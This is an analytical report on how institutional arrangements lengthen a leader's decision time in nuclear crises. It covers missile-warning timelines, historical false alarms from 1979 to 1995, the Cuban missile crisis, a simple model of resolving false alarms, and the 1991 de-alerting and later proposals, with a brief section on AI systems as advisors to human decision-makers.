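# Institutional designs that lengthen decision time in military crises

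## How long a leader has to decide in a nuclear crisis

A leader in a military crisis may have to decide before anyone has had time to check the facts. In the most extreme case, sensors indicate that nuclear missiles are in flight, and the leader has minutes to decide whether to fire back or wait. Governments have tried or considered several ways to give leaders more time. They can keep weapons in a state that takes hours or days to make ready for launch, give up firing on a sensor report, build forces and write orders for retaliation after an attack, open hotlines to the other side, or require the leader to consult someone first. Each has a drawback, usually that it somewhat weakens the threat that deters an attack, and specialists have argued for decades over whether the extra time is worth it.

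### Deterrence and the pressure to hurry

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing an adversary's leaders that they would lose more than they could gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends mostly on second-strike forces, which are nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Missile submarines are the standard example because an attacker currently has no good way to find American ones on patrol. Missiles in underground silos are more vulnerable because they cannot move and an enemy knows where they are.

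Vulnerable weapons undermine crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Their owner has a reason to fire them before losing them, the opponent has a reason to destroy them before they are fired, and each side can work out the other's reasons.

How fast either side could act depends on alert status, or how quickly crews can launch a weapon once they have the order. On an ordinary day, the United States can launch only its silo missiles and the missiles on patrolling submarines at very short notice, while bombers need time to get ready, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered. High alert allows a state to launch on warning, or fire its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. ("Launch under attack" often means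 the same practice with firmer confirmation.) The alternative is riding out an attack, which means waiting until it has landed before deciding whether and how to retaliate.

Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, argues that critics and defenders of American and Russian forces have talked past each other about the difference between being able to launch on warning and planning to do so, since both countries have the option and neither has committed itself to using it. Ford, a former American arms control official, also thinks alert status gets too much attention. A missile that can fire within minutes is worrying mainly when warning is also short and the leader has some reason to fire at once rather than wait. The leader's time to decide is then the quantity to watch. That seems right, and it means that a measure may slow the weapons down without giving the leader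 any longer to think.

In the United States, the president may order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, a rule known as sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history and critique of the rule, traces its first written form to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Nuclear command and control (often written NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that carry warnings to the president and orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American network has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

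### The arithmetic of the decision window

The decision window is the time between a leader learning of a threat and the last moment at which the leader can still order a given option. For a missile attack, subtraction gives its rough size:

*decision window = missile flight time − detection and assessment − emergency conference − sending and executing the order*

*Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, puts the flight time of a missile between Russia and the United States at just under 30 minutes. The American launch process takes about 2 minutes for silo missiles and 12 for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 28 and 18 minutes respectively to detect the attack, judge whether it is real, reach the president, explain the options and get an answer. The president's part is at most 12 minutes, a figure the paper takes from a 2012 commission of the disarmament group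 Global Zero.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out, step by step, how the time would be spent in a Russian missile attack. Blair was a launch control officer before he became a scholar of nuclear command.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the hot exhaust of the rising missiles |
| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are in the threat |
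| 4–9 | The president learns of it; whichever advisers are reachable join a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and proves his identity; the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
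| 22–27 | Silo missiles leave |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

The president has about seven minutes to decide, and new information keeps arriving during that time. Ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15. Chambers and colleagues describe a rule under which a warning counts as a viable threat only when two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, agree. On Blair's schedule, the second kind may not detect the missiles until most of the deliberation is over. Blair also notes that senior officials sometimes fail to join the call in time, in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

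A 1975 report from the research organisation RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019), fits the later part of his schedule. It gives about seven minutes as the time from a presidential decision to Minuteman silo missiles reaching high altitude. A Carter administration critique in the same collection accepts that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but adds that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

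As the last line of the table shows, the submarines in Blair's scenario fire after the Russian warheads have landed, so a president who waits loses none of the submarines at sea. Waiting does risk losing the silo missiles, the bombers still on their bases, and the leaders and communication links needed to deliver any order. The limit of a few minutes therefore applies only to some options, and the deadline differs by weapon.

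An attack from a submarine close to the American coast leaves much less time to decide. Such a missile could arrive in about 15 minutes, Blair wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Subtracting the launch times that Brown and Lewis use leaves 13 minutes for silo missiles and 3 for submarine missiles, and assessing the attack must also fit within that time. If the president is fully briefed only at minute 10, and the steps after the decision take another five minutes, the president has no time to decide. In the best case, the president joins at minute 4 and hears a one-minute briefing, the order goes out in one minute, and crews fire two minutes later, the fastest times that Knight-Boyle gives. That leaves seven minutes to decide, provided nothing goes wrong.

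Flatter flight paths, called depressed trajectories, could cut the flight time further. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing American and ex-Soviet submarine missiles could use them to attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, in roughly the time it takes to launch silo missiles. Destroying hardened targets such as silos would have required a manoeuvring warhead, so bombers and command posts were in more danger. But the CIA (1982) had seen no Soviet programme to develop such a capability and thought the missiles would need extensive modification or a redesign.

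### Why the published estimates differ

Estimates of the time a president has to decide range from six to twelve minutes. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoir, which Knight-Boyle quotes, of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope." Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service's paper on launch authority both put the time at less than ten minutes. Blair gives roughly six minutes in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, at most ten in The Japan Times (2017), and seven in his timeline.

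Much of the spread in the estimates comes from where people start and stop the clock. In Blair's timeline, the president learns of the threat between minutes 4 and 9 but begins to deliberate at minute 10, so counting from the first call gives 8 to 13 minutes instead of 7. Blair also leaves five minutes for all the silo missiles to launch before the earliest impact. If only the first of them must launch by then, the president can decide five minutes later and has 12 minutes instead of 7. The estimates also depend on the assumed attack, since a submarine close to shore halves the flight time. Knight-Boyle stops the clock when the ability to respond at all comes into doubt. That point depends on whether the command system survives, and it could come before or after the silos are lost.

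Analysts estimate these times from procedures, exercises and interviews, and no president has gone through the sequence under a real attack. A reasonable estimate of the time to decide is seven to twelve minutes for missiles launched from Russian territory, and zero to seven minutes for missiles launched from nearby waters.

### Crises that allow hours or days

Most paths to a nuclear decision differ from this one. Chambers and colleagues distinguish decision windows of minutes from windows of hours or a few days, and describe the situations that could produce each.

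They consider the most likely scenario to be a regional war in which an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon. Russia might do so in a war over the Baltic states, for example, hoping that the NATO allies would split or respond too slowly. An American president would feel pressure to answer before the adversary struck again, the military position worsened or allied support weakened. But that pressure would build over hours or days, with no definite deadline.

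A president might also want to destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons before the adversary uses them. The time to decide then depends on intelligence. Clear signs that a North Korean launch was imminent could leave minutes or hours, whereas ambiguous signs would set no definite deadline, but the risk would keep growing. Only a massive attack on American silos or the command system would strictly limit the decision to minutes. Chambers and colleagues rate this case as the least likely and the most dangerous.

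A president who considers using nuclear weapons when no attack is under way faces no deadline from incoming missiles. Knight-Boyle reports from interviews that officers who received an order in this situation would probably ask questions and call a conference of senior advisers.

With hours to decide, the National Security Council can meet in its normal form. Planners can put together a new strike option, at least a small one, and lawyers can review it, though Knight-Boyle found that a large strike for entirely new objectives would take longer to plan than a crisis allows. Officials can also revise the options as they learn more about the situation. Extra minutes to respond to a missile attack would do little for a president in the regional war, where the shortage is of a different kind. If Chambers and colleagues are right about the likelihoods, the decision is more likely to arise in the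 regional war.

### What six days made possible in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis shows what a government can do when it has longer to decide. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missile bases in Cuba. He and a close circle of advisers managed the confrontation for 13 days, according to Coleman's *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. Kennedy had a taping system, so much of the argument survives. The JFK Library's transcripts of the two White House meetings on 16 October run to 35 pages for the first and 52 for the second, held that evening.

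On that first day opinion leaned heavily towards force. The morning meeting ended with the Pentagon due to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The military chiefs met that afternoon. They recommended gathering more intelligence, then making surprise attacks on missiles, airfields, torpedo boats, air defences and tanks, and then preparing to invade, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*. A naval blockade had already come up, and General Maxwell Taylor listed it as a question in *Memorandum for the record, October 16*. But the same memorandum records a speaker as certain that the United States should at a minimum "take out all known missiles."

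By 20 October the advisers were comparing the options. According to National Security Council minutes at the JFK Library, one participant rejected an air-strike ultimatum as too risky and argued that the missiles would come out only if Washington offered something in return. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, cited a new intelligence estimate that the Soviets would not use force to push ships through a blockade. The air strike was still an option a day later, when Kennedy discussed it with McNamara and the generals, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). He chose the blockade, calling it a quarantine, and kept the heavier options in reserve.

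Kennedy gave his own account in a broadcast interview that December (The American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962). He said about 15 people had worked on the decision for five or six days and had frequently changed their views. He did not think he would "have chosen as prudently as we finally did" if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. Several members of Congress who first saw the evidence on the Monday suggested a different course, and Kennedy thought five days with the alternatives would have led them to agree with his choice.

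Kennedy was praising his own decision two months later, so his account is not impartial. Papers from the first day support his account on the main point, though, because they show where his advisers stood before the days of argument. They also show that the blockade was already under consideration at the start, and that the extra time let people find out what was wrong with the air strike. Time did not guarantee good advice. In the same interview, Kennedy recalled that his advisers had been unanimous, and wrong, before the failed Cuban landing of 1961. He had time to decide in 1962 because no missile was in the air, even though messages between Washington and Moscow took hours.

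### Where an AI advisor fits

An AI advisor assesses a situation, predicts an adversary's moves or recommends options to a leader, who makes the decision. Because it has no power to release a weapon, it is compatible with the 2024 American–Chinese statement on human control of nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) cites this statement.

An AI system's recommendation, like a general's, is more useful if people can check what it is based on. In Blair's seven minutes, a president could hear the conclusion and perhaps ask one question. With Kennedy's six days, staff could change the assumptions and rerun the analysis, compare the output with intelligence the system never had, and consult people who disagreed with it. American forces already use AI tools for parts of this work.

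Assessing any arrangement that lengthens decision time requires knowing how much time it adds and in which kind of crisis, what deliberation fits into that time (including checking AI advice), and how much it weakens deterrence. The effect on deterrence is the hardest to establish, partly because the short deadline may itself deter an attack. Chambers and colleagues argue that Russian leaders would be less willing to risk a disarming strike if they knew that an American president had only minutes to consider a reply, because they could not be confident of controlling what happened next.

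## False missile warnings from 1979 to 1995 and the value of extra minutes

More time helps a leader only if someone can use it to find out whether the warning is real. Past false alarms show how long checking took and what settled the question. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are well documented because officials explained them to President Jimmy Carter in memos that the government later declassified. Evidence about the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995 comes largely from recollections and press accounts.

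NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, collected American warning data and passed its analysis to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and silo missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated the alarms, describe three levels of telephone conference in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Duty officers held a missile display conference about any odd reading. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only a missile attack conference included the president, and by October 1980 nobody had convened one. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. The senators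 count four alarms in 1979 and 1980 that reached the middle level.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack because a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom 1979), by a White House military aide, passed on the explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote for Carter. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on the way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

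The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times: three minutes of test data, and eight minutes until NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The accounts may differ only because officers reached that conclusion before NORAD formally declared it.

Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes bomber crews going to their planes. Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Missile crews could have heard the warning without receiving an order, but the bomber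 account is harder to reconcile with the memo.

A famous telephone call makes it hard to say how close the alarm came to reaching Carter. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the story from a memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House aide. In Gates's account, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed nothing.

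The Archive dates this call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely to me because the June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and its fault filled the screens with the digit 2.

Gates blames an exercise tape, though, which was part of the November incident, so the story may combine the two nights. In either case, the alarm ended when the next call would have been to the president.

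Brown assured Carter that banning unannounced connections of the test computer had removed the danger of a repeat. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says NORAD also set up a separate test facility for $16 million. Before it opened, test data entered the system as real by other routes on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the second day, an operator in Australia had set a switch incorrectly. Officers monitoring both tests caught the errors quickly.

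### A faulty chip, June 1980

The alarms of June 1980 lasted longer, although officers disbelieved them sooner. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because the false numbers never appeared on their own screens.

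The first burst of false warnings, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the times for the longest alarm, on 3 June.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
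| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200; its duty officer calls a display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of them already landed; the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, the error was recognisable because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two to three minutes. The duty officer called the higher conference mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat, so most of the half hour was spent on follow-up after the error had been recognised.

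Nobody asked Carter for a decision. Two days later he saw a fact sheet, which Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the Pentagon with the president's questions. According to the fact sheet, the emergency command plane had taxied into position for take-off and stopped there.

On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and reproduced the false warning. SAC's crews started their engines a second time, and their alert lasted 17 minutes. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, ranks it below that level. Brown was more worried than he had been in November, and told Carter, "I consider the situation to be very serious." This time the equipment itself had caused the false warning.

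### Soviet satellites, September 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, recalled in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that he and his colleagues spent the first 15 seconds in shock. He judged the report false in less than five minutes, largely on a guess.

He guessed that the alarm was false because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, and Physics Today notes that they showed nothing. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) reports that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. The article also considers whether AI in early warning would give leaders more time or more false alarms.

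Messmer credits Petrov with saving the world from inadvertent escalation by not reporting an attack. But according to Peace Magazine, an alert went automatically to the general staff. If so, Petrov could influence what his superiors believed but could not keep the alarm from them. Before escalating, they would still have had to trust the satellite report even though radar had detected nothing. His judgment mattered, but how much depends on what those officers would have done without it.

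### A research rocket, January 1995

The Norwegian rocket of January 1995 came closest to a leader's decision, but it is also the least well documented of the four. Commonplace Facts (2015), a popular history blog, gives the usual version. Russian radar operators had not received notice of the launch and saw what looked like an American submarine-launched missile, on a path consistent with a high-altitude nuclear burst meant to blind their radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear response. The operators had ten minutes and took eight to conclude that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

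If those times are right, two minutes remained, but Yeltsin might have waited or refused to launch.

The 1995 alarm differed from the others because there was a real rocket. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, checking a different kind of sensor could expose the error. In 1995, a second sensor would have confirmed that something was flying, and the operators had to track it until its path became clear. In a case like this, waiting a few minutes provides information that even skilled operators could not have obtained earlier.

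Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that Russia's warning network could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect single launches. The website *Russian strategic nuclear forces* reported in March 2025 that the network seemed to be down to three satellites, and in December that its satellite segment was not in good shape. With few satellites, Russian officers depend more on radars, which detect missiles later and leave less time to check a warning.

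### How quickly doubt falls

A simple model gives a rough value for extra minutes. Suppose officers have the same chance of finding the error at every moment of a false alarm, so that in a short interval *dt* they find it with probability *dt/m*. Here *m* is the mean time they need. The share of false alarms still unresolved after *T* minutes is then

*U(T) = exp(−T/m)*

Every additional *m* minutes cuts the unresolved share to 37% of what it was.

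The documents allow a crude estimate of *m* from seven alarms: the two of June 1980, those of 1979, 1983 and 1995, and two more. In June 1978 a computer error set off a conference that lasted seven minutes, according to Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*. In March 1980 a conference about a Soviet training launch ended after five minutes, according to a memo published by the Office of the Historian. For the 1978 alarm, the March 1980 alarm, the two June 1980 alarms and those of 1979, 1983 and 1995, officers took roughly 7, 5, 3, 3, 6, 5 and 8 minutes to recognize that there was no attack, an average of about 5. The average rises to 13 minutes when measured to the formal end of the alert or conference, where that time is known.

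*T* comes from Blair's timeline. The president starts deliberating 9 minutes after the first satellite detection and has to choose by 16 minutes, so those are the times available to identify a false alarm before each step. The last column adds ten minutes. All the values of *m* are illustrative.

| Mean time to resolve | Unresolved after 9 minutes | After 16 minutes | After 26 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
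| 2 minutes | 1.1% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| 5 minutes | 17% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| 13 minutes | 50% | 29% | 14% |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 59% | 42% |

Ten extra minutes barely help with errors that officers can expose in two minutes, because officers would catch those before the original deadline anyway. The extra time helps most when errors take around 21 minutes to expose on average, raising the chance of catching them before the deadline by about 18 percentage points.

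The model overstates how quickly the remaining false alarms are resolved, because real alarms are a mixture of easy and hard cases, and the easy ones are resolved first. If 95% take an average of 2 minutes to resolve and 5% take an average of 30, then 3.0% of all alarms remain after 16 minutes, nearly all of them hard ones. Ten more minutes reduce that only to 2.1%, whereas a model using the overall average of 3.4 minutes would have predicted a 95% fall. A short average resolution time is therefore weak evidence that a rare hard case would be resolved before a president had to decide.

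In another respect it is too harsh. Warheads launched from Russia would land after about 30 minutes, so a leader able to wait that long would learn whether the attack was real, however confusing the screens were.

To be useful, waiting also has to bring in new information. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile was about to land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing this on the telephone and wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes." No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted impact time passed. The object was a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that he could have connected him and the president to the call instantly, but that they would have had only uncertain data. Bringing the president in earlier would have lengthened the deliberation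 without improving it.

Getting from unresolved alarms to a risk of war takes two more quantities:

*annual risk = serious false alarms per year × U(T) × chance that a leader launches on an unresolved alarm*

Suppose there are 2.4 serious alarms a year, close to the American rate in 1979 and 1980, and a 1% chance of launching if an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline. If alarms take a mean of 5 minutes to resolve and the deadline is 16 minutes, the annual risk of a launch is about 0.1%, and ten more minutes cut it to roughly 0.01%. If the mean is 13 minutes, the extra ten minutes cut the risk only from 0.7% to 0.3%. The 1% is a guess, and no recorded incident provides a better number, so the model is more useful for comparing deadlines than for estimating the danger.

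### What the near misses show

Officials found the false alarms reassuring. Brown concluded after the November 1979 alarm that the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people performed properly when the equipment failed. Chambers and colleagues take a similar view of present forces. They see a "low probability" that a president would feel pressed to launch weapons before losing them, and they would keep the ability to launch promptly while preparing advisers better.

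The political scientist Scott Sagan attributes the same events to a badly designed system. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape when the problem was how the parts fitted together. He also argues that the outcome could have been worse if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Blair thought that planning for launch under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, restates their shared claim that the command system is so tightly coupled that errors can spread through it faster than people can correct them.

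The events of 3 June 1980 partly support both sides. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because a conference was in progress and, by Hart and Goldwater's account, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. This is the kind of tight coupling that Sagan and Blair describe, but the only steps it triggered were precautions. Starting a bomber's engines protects it from destruction on the ground, while sending it to attack would have required many more orders from senior people.

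Precautions can still alarm the other side. After the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter in a message that Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed on. Brezhnev had read that no senior official knew of the alarm at the time, and he objected that the world could reach the brink of war without the president's knowledge. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

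NORAD fixed the faults it found. It changed the format of the line-check message and added a display of what it was sending out. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting crews. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

Sagan's point about a crisis matters most for decision time because an alarm is harder to dismiss when an attack is more likely. Suppose again that there are 2.4 serious false alarms a year. If the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year, a serious alarm is 2,400 times more likely to be false than real, and an officer like Petrov is right to doubt it. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 10% within a month, an alarm that month is only twice as likely to be false as real. Officers then need much stronger evidence to dismiss the same warning, and gathering it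 takes longer, but they have no more time to decide.

No false warning has led to a launch, but this puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. If *n* independent alarms have all ended safely, the highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves *(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*, or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. For four alarms, that rate is 53%. Counting years instead of alarms gives a tighter limit. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, dates the American missile-warning radars to 1960, and 66 years without a launch on false warning put the limit at about 4.5% a year. The chance of such a record would be about one in a thousand if the true risk were 10% a year and about one in two if it were 1%, so the record is not enough to distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.01%.

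Even this assumes that conditions stayed the same and that the public knows of every alarm. The one on 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012. The statistics also have a selection problem, since a failure might have left nobody to compile them.

The record also covers only false alarms, since no real attack has occurred, so it is not evidence that officers would have recognized one. A duty officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have had the same perfect record. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data.

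## Taking bombers and missiles off alert

De-alerting means changing weapons or their basing so that launching them takes hours, days or longer. The main argument for it is that a false alarm cannot trigger the launch of missiles that take a day to make ready. The United States and the Soviet Union both de-alerted weapons in 1991, within days and without a treaty, but the United States kept on alert most of the missiles that create the president's seven-minute deadline. Proposals to de-alert those missiles too have circulated since the 1990s.

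### The stand-down of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H.W. Bush announced on television that all American strategic bombers would stand down from alert immediately, along with the silo missiles due for retirement under START, an arms reduction treaty he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had signed in July. Bush also asked the Soviet Union to stand down its own missiles due for retirement and to keep its mobile missiles in their garrisons (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

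Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, signed the order the next morning. It covered 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991). General Colin Powell said they would all be off alert by the end of the day. Only 40 of the bombers were on short-notice alert at any one time, though those 40 could carry several hundred nuclear weapons.

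Crews put the bombers' weapons in storage. *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001), a Sandia National Laboratories study, estimates that the bombers could return to alert in days. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), which argues against further de-alerting, describes how the missiles were stood down in stages. Crews took the panels that enabled a launch out of the control centres and, over a few days, fitted safety switches. Later they removed the warheads and missiles, and by the end of 1997 the last silo was gone. The missile stand-down was therefore easy to reverse in its first days but eventually became irreversible. Cheney said that many of Bush's steps could be undone in 24 hours, and warned that they would not last unless Moscow responded.

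Gorbachev called Bush's package "very positive" and answered in early October by taking Soviet bombers and about 500 land-based missiles off alert. Some of what Bush offered had been Gorbachev's idea years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Neither side had ratified START yet, so neither could send inspectors. Bailey and Barish thought any move to re-arm the bombers would be highly visible. But outsiders could not easily see whether a panel was missing from an underground control room, so they had to take the missile stand-down largely on trust until the silos were dismantled.

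None of this gave a president much more time to decide. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and commanders can call them back, so having them on alert never forced a decision within minutes. That pressure came from 550 silo missiles, which stayed ready to fire. Standing down the bombers did remove one way for an alarm to spread, because crews were no longer waiting to start their engines as they had in June 1980, but it also made the bombers easy to destroy on the ground.

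Bush's request about mobile missiles may have shortened the time leaders in Moscow had to decide. Truck-mounted missiles are hard to find in the countryside but easy to hit in garrison. Karas notes that in the 1990s Russia kept most of its mobile missiles in garrison, where they had to be launched on warning to survive a surprise attack. By his count, neither country then had any bombers on alert, but crews could still launch 468 of 550 American silo missiles and about 500 of 755 Russian land-based missiles within minutes.

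### Bombers and missiles after New START

American officers have discussed putting bombers back on alert several times since. General David Goldfein, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said the effect would depend on who the adversary was and whether it was watching, according to The War Zone's *No, The USAF Hasn't Put Its Nuclear Bombers Back On 24/7 Alert*. Everstine (2021) reported in *US Could Put Bombers Back on Alert* that the head of Strategic Command warned Congress in 2021 that bombers could return to alert if the country moved away from its triad of bombers, silo missiles and submarines. A commission set up by Congress recommended in 2023 that the Air Force plan continuous patrols by its new B-21 bomber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture*. The 2021 warning is the most relevant to de-alerting because it suggests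 that reducing readiness in one part of the force may lead to an increase in another.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Gebara (2026), testifying to Congress for the Air Force, described the absence of formal limits. The 400 Minuteman III missiles now in silos carry one warhead each, and 30 of the 76 B-52 bombers can carry only conventional weapons, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Air Force Global Strike Command is prepared to add warheads to the missiles and make those bombers nuclear-capable if ordered. Converting the bombers could take years, since the law that allows the work sets a deadline of the end of 2029, according to the Nautilus Institute's *After New START*. There is some restraint for now. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign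 minister, said in February that Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

Adding warheads to silo-based missiles would not change their alert status, but it would add to the pressure to launch them quickly. Karas estimates that an attacker needs about two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. The attacker therefore uses more warheads than it destroys if the missile carries one, but fewer if it carries three, as the Minuteman III did in 1991. This gives the owner of a three-warhead missile more reason to launch it before it is hit.

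In past years, Congress has barred the Pentagon from using annual funds to make the silo missiles less ready, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* explains. The House Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Deterrence Legislative Summary* lists a ban on reducing their "responsiveness or alert status". Both chambers' defence bills for fiscal 2027 repeat it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) and *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026). The ban does not mention submarines, but a president who wanted to de-alert the silo missiles would need Congress to lift it.

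### Ways of slowing a missile down

The best-known proposal came from Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel in *Scientific American* in 1997. As Karas summarises it, the United States would go first by immobilising its Minuteman missiles, withdrawing the warheads that most threatened Russian silos, halving the number of submarines normally deployed, and leaving four warheads on each submarine missile. Submarine crews would change their routine so that missiles took about a day to prepare. The three expected Russia to follow because its own missiles would be in less danger.

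Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* later set out steps ranging from switches that crews could install immediately to depots that would take four to six years to arrange. Blair also wanted to drop prompt launch from the war plans, a change of policy rather than hardware. In 2015, a Global Zero commission again proposed de-alerting in phases. The times and verification judgments in this table come from Blair and Karas.

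| Measure | Time to reverse | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|
| Set safety switches in silos; leave a launch device off submarine tubes | About 24 hours for most of the force | To a modest degree |
| Disable a missile's power or guidance | Hours, or days at most | By sampling, though hidden backups are hard to rule out |
| Block silo doors | Hours for each silo | By inspection; satellite pictures are not enough |
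| Keep submarines at sea but not ready to fire | Hours to about a day | No |
| Keep submarines out of range | A day or more of sailing | Yes, by asking a chosen submarine to surface |
| Store warheads in silos or tubes next to their missiles | Days to weeks | Fairly well, if inspectors can monitor warheads too |
| Move warheads to depots on land | Weeks to months for most of the force | Only with an exact count of every warhead |

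The safety switch is the simplest of these measures. It sits inside the silo and blocks outside launch signals, so someone has to go to each silo and reset the switch before the missile can be launched remotely. Detargeting, which both countries announced in the 1990s, adds almost no delay because crews can reload the targets within minutes. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the targets have been reloaded.

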